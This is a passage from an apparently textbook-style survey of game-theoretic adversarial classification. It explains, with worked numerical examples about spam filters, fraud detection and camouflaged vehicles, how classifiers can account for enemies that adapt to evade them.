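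The logistic version uses the loss ln(1 + e^score), which rises steadily for high scores and is nearly flat for low ones. The enemy therefore makes little change to items that the classifier would pass anyway. With the weights of 2 and 1 from the earlier example, it lowers a score of 3 by about 0.89 and a score of −3 by about 0.05.

Brückner and Scheffer checked whether this pattern appeared in e-mail, with a single player representing all senders, honest and dishonest. When alterations carried a small penalty, the logistic version predicted about 32 added or deleted words in each spam message and 3 in each legitimate one. With a larger penalty, it predicted about 16 in spam and practically none in legitimate mail. They had not designed the model to treat spam and legitimate mail differently.

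Both the linear and the logistic enemy gain from any drop in the score, even one that doesn't change the label. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer spent money only to get a message past the filter, which seems closer to how a tank crew would think.

### The test on later e-mail

Brückner and Scheffer used four collections of e-mail: one from a commercial provider, one from public mailing lists, one of their own private mail, and the public research collection TREC 2007. Each contained between 75,000 and 170,000 messages.

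They set aside the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection for training, and trained every method 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from that set. They split the later messages into 20 chronological batches. For each batch they compared every pair of methods on the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that were spam. They counted a win only when the difference was significant at the 5% level.

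Each pair of methods was compared 80 times across four collections. The table lists wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons showed no significant difference. In the Nash model, both sides choose at the same time.

| Opponent | Stackelberg, logistic version | Nash model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69–6 | 72–0 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57–5 | 72–0 |
| Support vector machine for invariances | 30–18 | 40–6 |
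| Stackelberg, worst-case version | 48–9 | 57–2 |
| Stackelberg, linear version | 23–10 | 33–17 |
| Each other | 16–14 | 14–16 |

Brückner and Scheffer emphasise that the logistic version won more often than it lost against every rival. But it beat the Nash model by only 16 to 14, with no significant difference in the other 50 comparisons, and the Nash model had a better balance of wins and losses than the logistic version against each of the other five rivals. The results therefore support modelling the enemy as having its own interests, instead of assuming it wants whatever hurts the fielder most. They provide little evidence on whether the fielder gains by modelling itself as the side that moves first.

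On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer believe the training and test messages came from nearly the same distribution, so the enemy had hardly changed its behaviour. In their experiments on the provider's mail, the advantage of the game models shrank as the number of training messages grew towards 3,200, and the game models took much longer to train than the ordinary methods.

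The later spam may have been a response to the filters people were using at the time, but none of it was a response to the filters in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that the logistic version accounts in advance for some of the ways spam actually changes. It does not measure what the error rate would be if a provider committed to the filter and spammers studied it.

### Features that are either present or absent

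Theorem 1 assumes that the enemy can change a feature by any fraction, but a word is either in an e-mail or not, and a barrel cover is either on or off. Strictly speaking, even the e-mails in the experiment fail this condition, because Brückner and Scheffer recorded only which words each message contained. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many such records, so they cannot form a continuous space.

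Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, make this objection and offer an alternative for binary features. Their enemy also weighs the benefit of evasion against the penalty for changing an input, and it can swap one feature for another, as when a spammer uses a synonym. They solve the fielder's problem exactly with mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation where some quantities must be whole numbers. Because the full list of enemy replies is too long to write down, the method starts with a few and adds others as needed.

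This exact method works for linear classifiers but becomes slow on large problems. Li and Vorobeychik therefore propose a simpler routine. It attacks the current classifier, adds the altered inputs to the training data, retrains and repeats. The routine works with almost any classifier and any model of the attack. If it converges, it minimises an upper bound on the fielder's loss after the enemy's reply. In their experiments it did nearly as well as the exact method.

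*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies a similar approach to images. For each setting of the classifier's weights, an outside attack program returns altered images, which the training method uses without needing a formula for the enemy's goals. In principle, a team with nets and paint could replace the program, but it could answer far fewer queries than training normally requires.

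### Finding the best classifier instead of a good one

Even after Theorem 1 removes a level, the remaining problem can have many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Standard software may stop at one of these even when a much better classifier exists. The fielder would then have a model that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, and could not tell this from the software's output.

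Later researchers solved this for one special case, in which both sides use squared loss. The enemy has a score z that it would like each input to receive, and it minimises (w · x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖², where γ sets the cost of alterations. With α = ‖w‖²/γ, the score after the enemy's best reply is

(w · x + αz) / (1 + α).

The new score is a weighted average of the original score and the score the enemy wants. If a vehicle scores 1 and the enemy wants −1, the new score is 0.6 when α = ¼ and 0 when α = 1.

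*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) used this structure to turn the game into a single convex problem, which has no misleading local optima. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) found a faster form, a search for the best point on the surface of a sphere. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), by Wei, Xu and colleagues, gave a simpler algorithm for that form and proved that it reaches the best solution overall. In the paper's tests, the algorithm matched the accuracy of earlier solvers in much less time.

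Squared loss describes evasion rather badly, though. If an input already scores below z, the formula has the enemy spend effort to raise the score. A crew whose vehicle already looks less like a tank than it needs to would not make it look more like one. Wei and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the squared-loss version, and they note that the general problem remains NP-hard.

### Enemies with several best replies

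Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop the assumptions that the enemy's problem is convex and has only one solution. Their enemy generates new messages instead of editing existing ones, choosing how often each of 1,000 common words should appear. Different choices can fool the filter equally well, so the pessimistic rule for ties matters again. The drawback is that their algorithm looks for points that satisfy only necessary conditions for an optimum, so the point it finds may not be optimal.

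They trained filters on the 2,000 earliest messages from a collection of 68,338 e-mails and tested them separately on each later year. They did the same with about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories. On e-mail, the new model generally did worse than plain logistic regression up to 2001 but better in later years. It beat Brückner and Scheffer's model in every year from 2003. On reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's model did better from 2004 to 2006, and the new model matched or beat it from 2007.

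These comparisons with the older model count a year as a success if at least one setting of the new model did well. The main setting was how much data the enemy could generate, from 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set. The lowest amounts usually worked best and the highest worst. A fielder would have to pick the amount before seeing the enemy's reply, so its results would probably be worse.

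The new model was also very sensitive to where the computation started. Benfield and colleagues attribute this to the lack of limits on what the enemy could generate, and they found that starting from existing messages helped.

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on how far the modelled enemy can change a message. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and the altered list must stay similar to the original, as measured by the angle between them. In the paper's example, a spammer rewrites a warning about a compromised account as one about an account in danger. The new message gets past the filter and has a similarity of 0.992 to the old one. A string of random letters would suit the modelled enemy even better, but its similarity is only 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 excludes it.

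The limit improved performance a little and made results vary far less across 100 random starting points. The loosest limit the researchers tried, 0.9, consistently gave the worst typical performance, perhaps because it still allowed messages that no spammer would send. For vehicles, a comparable limit would have to exclude disguises that no crew could build or drive under, and image similarity may be a poor guide to which disguises those are.

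### When the fielder has the costs wrong

Even with these improvements, the fielder may not know what the enemy's countermeasures cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a fielder who must commit once and cannot learn from the enemy's reply. They prove that for any two different cost structures of a certain kind, there is a distribution of inputs on which each structure allows a perfect linear classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs may do no better than a coin toss under the true ones.

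The distribution in that proof is deliberately unfavourable, so they also analyse two ordinary bell curves. Let the class means be −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, as in the paint example, except that inputs of both classes can now raise their scores. If the fielder misjudges by ε how far the scores can move, their formula gives

extra error = Φ(2) − ½[Φ(2 − ε) + Φ(2 + ε)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The extra error is 1.4 percentage points for ε = 0.5, 5.7 points for ε = 1 and 22.7 points for ε = 2.

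Errors about how much effort a countermeasure takes matter most when it takes little. If escaping is worth 1 to the enemy and each unit of movement subtracts a fixed amount from that gain, the enemy can move up to 1 divided by that amount before escaping stops being worthwhile. A fielder who believes the amount is 2 when it is 1.5 misjudges this distance by 0.17, while one who believes it is 1 when it is 0.5 misjudges it by 1, although both are wrong about the amount by 0.5.

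Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that deliberately assuming low costs doesn't solve the problem, because some alterations correct the classifier's mistakes, as when deserving loan applicants raise their scores. Even against an enemy whose alterations never help the classifier, this cautious assumption can lead the fielder to choose the worse model. If heat shielding really cost 36 points and disguise 20, a fielder who assumed that both were free would choose B and miss 35% of vehicles, when model A would have missed 5%.

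A better estimate can lead to a worse result. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for games in which one side predicts a fact and commits to a strategy, and its opponents know the truth when they reply. The same can happen in the two-model example with random odds. Suppose heat shielding carries a 20-point penalty, as before, and the fielder chooses p just below the level its own estimate allows.

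| Fielder's estimate of the cost | Probability of using A | Enemy's reply | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 35% | Does nothing | 6.9% |
| 20.1 | about 52% | Shields heat | 26.5% |

The estimate of 20.1 is fifty times closer to the truth, but acting on it takes the fielder just past the point where the enemy changes its reply. Handina and colleagues show that such points are common in a class of games. As the number of moves grows, at least half of the leader's possible strategies lie close to such a point, although crossing the point doesn't always change the leader's payoff much.

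The fielder can protect itself by keeping away from these points. If it uses A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, the enemy does nothing and the miss rate is 7.25%. The enemy would find heat shielding worthwhile only if it cost 8.25 points less than estimated, and disguise only if it cost 8.5 points less. With B alone, the miss rate is 8%, and disguise becomes worthwhile if it costs 3 points less than estimated. The mixture therefore has a lower miss rate and leaves more room for error, as long as the enemy can't see which model is drawn. If it could, it would shield heat against A, and the average miss rate would be 16%.

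## The view that reliability is an expectation over possible enemies

A fielder who cannot settle on one figure for what a countermeasure costs the enemy can keep several figures and give each a probability. Suppose its analysts think there is a 70% chance that disguising a vehicle's shape costs the enemy too much, and a 30% chance that it is worthwhile. Model B, from the earlier examples, misses 8% of vehicles in the first case and 35% in the second, so its expected miss rate is

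0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 35 = 16.1%.

On this view, the 16.1% is the classifier's reliability. It is an odd error rate because it occurs in neither case, but it lets the fielder compare models without claiming to know the enemy's payoffs.

The same averaging works when the fielder mixes models. Suppose shielding heat carries a penalty of 20 points for either enemy, while disguise carries a penalty of 30 points for the first enemy and 10 for the second. The fielder announces the same odds as before, using model A slightly less than 52% of the time, and keeps each draw secret. The first enemy again does nothing and escapes 6.5% of the time. The second disguises its vehicles and escapes 22.1% of the time. The expected miss rate is 11.1%, five points lower than with B alone.

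This is a small *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, in which the leader commits to a strategy knowing only the probabilities of the follower's possible types, where a type is a set of payoffs. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* notes that finding the best commitment in such games is NP-hard. A direct search has to consider every combination of replies, one from each type. If the enemy has three moves, there are 9 combinations for two types and 59,049 for ten.

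### What the enemy knows about the fielder's beliefs

In a Bayesian game, the list of types and their probabilities are common knowledge. The enemy knows its own type, knows that the fielder assigns 70% probability to one type and 30% to another, and knows that the fielder knows this. Both sides then choose their best strategies.

*Adversarial risk analysis* drops the assumption of common knowledge and treats only the fielder as a player. The enemy's move becomes an uncertain event, which the fielder forecasts by simulating the enemy's decision. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) applied the method to classifiers in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* because they considered common knowledge unrealistic in security.

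Both approaches give the same 16.1%. An enemy who can see that it faces model B only has to compare its own payoffs, so what it thinks the fielder believes doesn't matter. The two approaches can give different figures when the enemy has to guess what the classifier will do.

### Forecasting the enemy's move

The method of Naveiro and colleagues extends the one that Dalvi and colleagues used for spam. The fielder estimates how common each class is, and how often each kind of image occurs in each class, from data that nobody has tampered with. It also decides how bad each kind of mistake is. The new ingredient is the probability that the enemy would turn an original image x into the observed image x′. The fielder reports a target if

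the sum over x of P(enemy turns x into x′) × P(x | target) > t.

When the two classes are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, t is P(x′ | non-target). It rises if non-targets are more common or false alarms are more serious. If the fielder knew the enemy's payoffs and beliefs, every probability of alteration would be 0 or 1, and the sum would reduce to the one in Dalvi and colleagues' model.

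The earlier example of hot engines and gun barrels shows the effect of the extra probabilities. In that example, 1,000 armoured vehicles and 1,000 lorries showed heat, a barrel, both or neither, and the crews of the armoured vehicles could cover their barrels. Let q be the fielder's probability that a crew whose vehicle shows both signs will cover the barrel. The fielder then expects 810(1 − q) armoured vehicles to show both signs, compared with 40 lorries, and 90 + 810q to show heat alone, compared with 160 lorries. The fielder labels each kind of image with the more common class.

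| Fielder's q | Images reported as targets | Misses if crews cover barrels | Misses if they don't | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8.6% | Heat with barrel | 100% | 19% | 4% |
| 8.6% to 95.1% | Anything hot | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Above 95.1% | Heat without barrel | 10% | 91% | 16% |

If a fielder is nearly certain, in either direction, and turns out to be wrong, the classifier fails badly. A fielder with some doubt reports everything hot and misses 10% in both cases, but gets more false alarms. Nobody could measure q to within a few points, but its exact value hardly matters here.

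To estimate q, the fielder simulates the crew's decision. For each possible alteration, the crew averages its payoffs for being detected and for being missed, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is, and it picks the alteration with the highest average. The fielder doesn't know the crew's payoffs or probabilities, so it draws them at random from distributions that express its own beliefs about them and finds the crew's best choice for each draw. The estimate of q is the share of draws in which the crew covers its barrel.

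Suppose escape is worth 4 units and the fielder thinks a cover could cost anything from 2 to 6, with all values equally likely. If the crew is sure a cover will work, it uses one in half of the draws. If it thinks covers work three times in four, a cover is worth 3 units and the crew uses one in a quarter of the draws. Naveiro and colleagues use gamma distributions for the payoffs, partly because an analyst can set one from a best guess and an opinion about the spread.

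The crew's estimate of its chance of detection is harder to model. If the crew knew the classifier would report everything as hot, it would not bother to cover its barrel. The forecast therefore depends on what the crew thinks the fielder will do, which depends on what the crew thinks the fielder expects of it, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues would normally stop at the level where they have no more information and assume little beyond it. In their experiment they stop earlier, and centre the crew's estimate on the probability the fielder would assign to the altered input being malicious.

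### A test on tampered e-mail

The main experiment used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 e-mails, of which 1,813 are spam. The filter recorded which of 54 words each message contained. Naveiro and colleagues trained the filter on three quarters of the messages, simulated an attack on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The spammer's payoff was 5 if a message got through and -5 if it didn't. The spammer could add at most one word to a message, which lowered the payoff by 0.5.

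With fairly confident beliefs about the spammer, the new filter was right 91.9% of the time. It missed 17.7% of spam and blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. Ordinary naive Bayes was right 76.1% of the time under the same attack and missed half the spam. (The paper gives naive Bayes a false-alarm rate of 68.0%, which is incompatible with that accuracy. A rate of 6.8% would fit.)

A second test used three collections and let the spammer add two words. To save time, the filter checked only about half of the possible originals for each altered message.

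| Collection | Misses, naive Bayes | Misses, new filter | False alarms, naive Bayes | False alarms, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 60.1% | 18.7% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 100% | 30.5% | 28.3% | 13.2% |
| Ling-Spam | 100% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

These improvements are large, but the fielder's beliefs were right on average. The simulated spammer's gains and costs were exactly the means of the distributions representing the fielder's uncertainty about them.

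Naveiro and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the spammer's estimate of its chance of being caught. They compared their filter, which allowed for uncertainty about this estimate, with one that treated the assumed value as certain. When the spammer's estimate was close to the assumed value, the two did about equally well, and a filter built with exaggerated uncertainty did worse. When the estimate was far from the assumed value, their filter did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89% in one version of the test and above 87% in another. However, both versions spread the errors around the assumed value and kept the gains and costs fixed, so they tested a fielder who is unsure of the enemy but not one who is systematically wrong about it.

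Computing time also limits this approach. If a spammer could change any of the 54 words, a given message could have come from any of 2^54 originals. Even with one added word, the filter's miss rate rose from 17.7% to 37.0% when it considered only a tenth of the possible originals. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) proposed simulating the attacks during training instead, which suits neural networks and other large models.

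### One ceiling for each type of enemy

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) take the Bayesian-game approach and ask which classifier is best if the fielder may use any classifier. They extend the model of Dritsoula and colleagues. An enemy of type i who produces input v gains Uᵢ(v) if it escapes and loses Lᵢ(v) if the classifier catches it. The fielder's loss from an attack equals the enemy's gain, and false alarms add to the fielder's losses. Only the enemy knows its type, but both sides know everything else.

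The number of possible classifiers is enormous, but for the payoffs it matters only how likely the fielder is to report each input. Call this probability π(v). Type i's average gain from v is then Uᵢ(v) − π(v)(Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)). If the fielder wants to hold this type to an average gain of at most Gᵢ, it needs

π(v) ≥ (Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)).

Reporting an input more often than necessary only adds false alarms. The best π(v) is therefore the largest of these minimums across all types, or zero if none is positive. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that an equilibrium strategy always has this form, so the fielder needs to find only one number, Gᵢ, for each type, however many inputs there are. To apply the strategy, it draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and reports every input whose π(v) reaches it. If the payoffs are linear in the features, this is equivalent to using one linear classifier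 per type and reporting an input when any of them flags it.

Suppose a shape under a tarpaulin could be a supply truck or a missile launcher. Escaping detection is worth 2 to the enemy if the shape is a truck and 10 if it is a launcher, and being detected is worth nothing in either case. To limit the enemy's expected payoff to 1 for a truck, the fielder must report the shape with probability at least 1 − 1/2, or 50%. To limit it to 4 for a launcher, the probability must be at least 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The fielder therefore uses 60%, which meets both limits.

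Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the result with 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated thief who chooses the amount, keeps it if undetected and gets nothing otherwise. The strategy blocked €700 payments about 90% of the time when blocking an honest payment cost the bank 0.6% of its amount, and about 10% of the time when it cost 7.4%. By the formula, the 90% rate corresponds to a ceiling of about €70. Payments below €70 always go through, and a thief who tries for more still averages €70. Because the example has only one type of thief, it shows the shape of the strategy but doesn't test how well it works under uncertainty.

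Type i cannot average more than its ceiling, Gᵢ, even if the fielder has misjudged how common that type is. The fielder's probabilities affect only how high it sets each ceiling, so getting them wrong just makes the strategy wasteful. The ceilings no longer hold if the fielder is wrong about Uᵢ or Lᵢ, and a type missing from the list has no ceiling.

### Whose probabilities

Critics can fairly ask where the 70% came from. Analysts who agree on every test result could still disagree about how likely it is that disguise is too costly, and model B's expected miss rate depends on that probability. The rate is 16.1% if the probability is 70%, 21.5% if it is 50%, and 10.7% if it is 90%.

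An e-mail provider faces many spammers, so its probabilities can be frequencies, which it can check against the spam that arrives. An army more often faces one opponent with fixed costs, so the 70% measures only the analysts' confidence. Model B would then miss either about 80 or about 350 of 1,000 vehicles, depending on those costs, and more missions would not bring the total closer to the expected 161.

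The expected miss rate also doesn't show how high the miss rate could be. Suppose a third model, C, misses 17% of vehicles whatever the enemy does. B has a lower expected miss rate, 16.1%, but a 30% chance of missing 35% of vehicles, more than twice as many as C. A fielder who could survive a 17% miss rate but not a 35% one should choose C. Adversarial risk analysis can allow for this because it maximises expected utility, and the fielder may count a high miss rate as disproportionately bad. If harm grows with the square of the miss rate, the expected harm is 289 for C and about 412 for B, so C is better, though these scores are no longer error rates.

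Rare enemies are even easier to overlook. If there is a 1% chance that the enemy has found a way to hide every vehicle from B, and B otherwise misses 8%, the expected miss rate is 8.9%. Someone who saw only that figure would not know that B might miss every vehicle. Reporting each rate with its probability avoids this problem and takes only one more line.

### Enemies who make mistakes

So far every type of enemy has picked its best move without fail. *Quantal response* is a standard way to drop this assumption. The enemy chooses each move with a probability that rises with its payoff:

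P(move) is proportional to exp(λ × payoff of the move).

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) writes this rule in terms of costs and calls λ the rationality coefficient. At λ = 0 the enemy chooses without regard to cost, and as λ grows its behavior approaches a best response.

Against model B, with penalties of 20 points for heat shielding and 30 for disguise, the enemy's payoffs are 8 for doing nothing, −8 for heat shielding and 5 for disguise.

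| λ | Chance of disguise | Model B's expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 18.3% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 9.3% |
| Very large | 0% | 8% |

The fielder does best against a perfectly rational enemy. The 8% depends on the enemy realising that disguise isn't worth the trouble, but a less careful enemy sometimes disguises its vehicles anyway.

Quantal response also smooths the sudden jump in the earlier example, where model B's miss rate went from 8% to 35% as the cost of disguise fell from 28 points to 26. With λ at 0.5, the miss rate rises from 18.2% to 24.8%. This seems more realistic for an army in which many officers make separate decisions. But the fielder must also supply λ. Chen and colleagues tested their methods only in simulations, not against human opponents.

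### Learning which enemy it is

A fielder who meets the same enemy repeatedly could replace its initial beliefs with evidence. Occasional mistakes by the enemy make this easier. A perfectly rational enemy who leaves its vehicles plain against model B reveals only that disguise costs more than 27 points. But if λ is 0.5 and the enemy disguises its vehicles 38% of the time, the fielder can work out that disguise costs about 28 points.

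Chen and colleagues go further and let the leader choose its moves partly to learn the follower's unknown cost. The most informative move is the one that makes the follower's likely replies depend most on that cost. In the example, the fielder would learn little about disguise by using model A, because disguise is nearly useless against it. To learn more, it would have to use B and accept some extra misses. The method assumes that the leader already knows the form of the follower's cost function and only needs to estimate its parameters.

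A leader who knows nothing about the follower's payoffs has worse prospects. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) studies a leader who meets a follower of a randomly drawn type in each round. The leader's *regret* is the total payoff lost compared with using the best commitment from the start. If the leader sees only the follower's action, some games are too hard for any learning method. When each payoff takes 32 bits to write down, the regret can be of the order of 2^64. In these games only a tiny region of the leader's strategies gives any payoff, and all strategies outside it produce the same feedback, so the leader can only find it by guessing.

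Bollini and colleagues give a method for the case where the leader also learns the follower's type after each round. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. To save time, the method ignores types that appear too rarely at each stage. This is reasonable for keeping average regret low, but the leader learns last about the rare enemy who could do the most damage.

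A military fielder is usually closer to the harder case. It may find netting on the vehicles it detects, but it does not observe what the netting cost the enemy. However, the impossibility result concerns specially constructed games, and a fielder with a short list of plausible costs faces a much easier problem.

Outside information can help too. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) lets the leader see some context before each round, such as camera footage that helps wildlife rangers predict what kind of intruder is coming. It finds that the leader needs to tell types apart only when they call for different strategies. In the two-model example, a fielder doesn't have to know whether disguise costs 30 points or 50, since B is the right choice either way. But the results assume that the leader knows every type's payoffs, sees the true type after each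 round, and has a set of candidate rules that includes a perfect one. An enemy who could plant false signals would undermine the last assumption.

Good results do not prove that the fielder has judged the enemy correctly. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies a leader who plans a series of moves and then replans partway through. In one example, the leader's total cost is 1,493.9 with the correct model of the follower and 1,390.6 with a wrong one, because the leader with the correct model accepts high costs early for a long plan that it later abandons. A fielder who replaces its classifier halfway through a campaign could be in a similar position. In 1,000 simulated encounters between vehicles trying to avoid a collision, it was not rare for a wrong model to do better, but on average the correct model still came closest to the lowest possible cost,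 and wrong models had considerably higher costs.

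## What the enemy is assumed to know about the model

The enemy may also be uncertain about which classifier it faces. In the two-model example with free countermeasures, the fielder could guarantee a miss rate of at most 35% by always using model B, but at most 24.2% by drawing a model at random and keeping the draw secret.

Real secrets leak some of the time. Suppose the fielder draws A 23 times out of 53, and the enemy discovers the result of the draw on a fraction s of missions. It then causes a miss rate of 37.2% on those missions and 24.2% on the rest, so the average is

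24.2 + 13.0s per cent.

If half the draws leak, the average miss rate is 30.7%, which is still better than using B every time. The fielder should keep the same odds as long as s is below 5/6, and use B alone above that. A mixture can therefore help even when the enemy usually learns the draw, but its expected miss rate depends heavily on how often that happens.

A Stackelberg model of a single classifier sets s at 1, which assumes full disclosure. Brückner and colleagues consider this assumption pessimistic in most cases, because e-mail providers and credit card companies don't publish complete descriptions of their defences. Armies publish even less, although an enemy may capture equipment or steal files.

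### Choosing without seeing the other side's move

In the *Nash prediction game* of Brückner and colleagues, neither side sees the other's choice. The fielder still chooses weights w and the enemy still chooses an altered sample X′, with the same cost functions as in the Stackelberg prediction game. In equilibrium, the weights w\* and the altered sample X\* are best responses to each other.

The fielder has good reason to use w\* only if it expects the enemy to play X\*. According to Brückner and colleagues, it can expect this of a rational enemy when both sides choose at the same time, know all the costs and available moves, and minimise their own costs, and when the game has only one equilibrium.

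Under these conditions, the enemy has no information about the fielder's move but knows a great deal about everything else. An enemy who knew the fielder's cost function, including the training data, could calculate w\*. It would then learn nothing by stealing the finished filter, and its best reply would still be X\*. The choices must still be simultaneous, because a fielder who knows that the enemy will inspect the filter before replying can influence the reply by choosing other weights. In that case, w\* may no longer be the fielder's best choice.

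This game is not zero-sum, so w\* does not guarantee a limit on the harm an irrational enemy can do. An enemy who acts from habit or miscalculates may do more harm than the equilibrium predicts.

The game has at least one equilibrium if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and each side's set of moves is convex and bounded. For the equilibrium to be unique, Brückner and colleagues also require the two losses to have the same second derivative at every score. Logistic losses meet this condition. On a spam message, the fielder's loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)) and the enemy's is ln(1 + e^score). These losses move in opposite directions as the score changes, but both have the second derivative e^score/(1 + e^score)².

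The penalties must also be large enough. With logistic losses and equal weight on every message, it is sufficient that

ρ_F × ρ_E ≥ 1,

where ρ_F is the fielder's penalty on large weights and ρ_E is the enemy's penalty on alterations. The more freely the enemy can alter its messages, the more cautious the fielder's weights have to be. This bound seems to leave some slack. When Brückner and colleagues restarted their algorithm from random points, it found the same equilibrium every time even if the product was only a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria.

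A fielder can choose its own loss function and penalty, but not the enemy's. Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature "a crucial restriction", and a real opponent need not satisfy it. They also had trouble with the condition that both sides know the costs. They tried to estimate ρ_E from the 2,000 messages that followed the training period, but changing it had almost no effect on the filter's performance on them, so they set the value by hand.

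One experiment compared ordinary logistic regression with its Nash version, first on mail that senders had left unchanged and then on mail they had altered according to the equilibrium. The scores are F-measures averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Collection | Ordinary filter, mail unaltered | Nash filter, mail unaltered | Ordinary filter, mail altered | Nash filter, mail altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
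| Commercial provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter performs 0.033 worse if nobody attacks and 0.013 better if somebody does, so on average it is the better choice only if the probability of an attack is above about 70%. On the mailing lists, that threshold is about 14%.

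The table doesn't show the effect of a leak. The simulated enemy worked from its own sample of 400 messages and made the same alterations whichever filter it faced. The 0.912 is therefore the ordinary filter's score against an enemy who wrongly expects the Nash filter. An enemy who had stolen the ordinary filter could have designed its alterations for that filter.

### Why the fielder draws its threshold at random

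The game studied by Dritsoula and colleagues usually has no equilibrium in which each side makes a single fixed choice, so it matters a great deal whether the enemy can see the fielder's random draw. One of their numerical examples shows why. An attacker can access a protected computer up to 100 times. The attacker gains 1 from each access and keeps these gains even if the classifier later detects the attack, but loses 120 if detected. Ordinary users access the computer about 20 times on average. One user in five is an attacker, and the fielder loses 140 for each false alarm.

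Suppose the fielder flags everyone with at least 32 accesses. An attacker who works this out will stop at 31 and never be caught. By the paper's payoff formula, 32 is still the best fixed threshold against an attacker who knows it, because a lower one would flag too many ordinary users and a higher one would let the attacker take more. The fielder loses about 33 units per attacker, including losses from false alarms.

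A random threshold does better. If the attacker is to gain nothing from one more access, that access must raise the expected cost of detection by 1. The probability of detection must therefore rise by 1/120 with each access, and the fielder can arrange this by giving each threshold a probability of 1/120. In general, the rule for rewards r₁ < r₂ < … and a detection cost c is

probability of threshold rᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c.

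False alarms determine where the range of thresholds begins. With the numbers above, the range runs from 24 to 100. The fielder uses each of these 77 thresholds with probability 1/120 and flags nobody with the remaining probability of 43/120. An attacker who makes n accesses, with n at least 23, gains n − 120 × (n − 23)/120, which is always 23. The fielder's loss per attacker falls from 33 to about 25.5.

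The attacker has to randomise too, or the fielder would settle on the threshold that catches it. In equilibrium, the attacker imitates the heaviest ordinary users. Above 23 accesses, it chooses each number in proportion to how often ordinary users reach that number, so the fielder has no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

By the same formulas, the classifier at this equilibrium misses 97.9% of attackers and flags 0.45% of ordinary users. A buyer who saw only the first figure would probably reject the classifier, although it cuts the attacker's gain from 100 to 23. The miss rate is high because attackers restrain themselves in response to the classifier. It would miss only 36% of attackers who made all 100 accesses.

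So a single error rate is a poor summary of a randomised classifier. Each threshold has its own miss rate and false-alarm rate, and the average depends on how the enemy spreads its attacks. The fielder could instead report the probability of detecting an attack of each size, and the most that any attack can gain on average.

Dritsoula and colleagues point out that the fielder's strategy limits its losses even against an attacker who isn't rational, such as one who runs an automated script without adapting it. A unique equilibrium matters less in their game than in the Nash prediction game, because their game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game and all its equilibria give the fielder the same payoff.

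As in the two-model example, the fielder must keep the draw secret. An attacker who learned each day's threshold could stop one access short of it, or make all 100 accesses on days when the fielder flags nobody. The attacker's average gain would rise from 23 to about 75, more than the 31 available against the fixed threshold of 32.

The example suits a computer network better than a battlefield, since a vehicle that is detected and destroyed doesn't keep its reward. Dritsoula and colleagues say their model also doesn't fit a filter that blocks spam before anyone reads it. Roussillon and Loiseau later let the reward depend on escaping, and still found a random threshold.

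Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated another kind of secret, a feature that the enemy doesn't know the classifier uses. At first, the fielder counts only accesses to a valuable server. It then also measures how many of a user's connections fail, often a sign that someone is probing the network. The fielder's payoff rises while the enemy is unaware of this and falls once the enemy finds out and adapts. After both sides have adjusted to each other, the fielder is still better off than with one feature, but most of the benefit has gone. A trial against an enemy who doesn't know about a new feature would therefore measure only the temporary gain.

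### What an enemy can learn by asking

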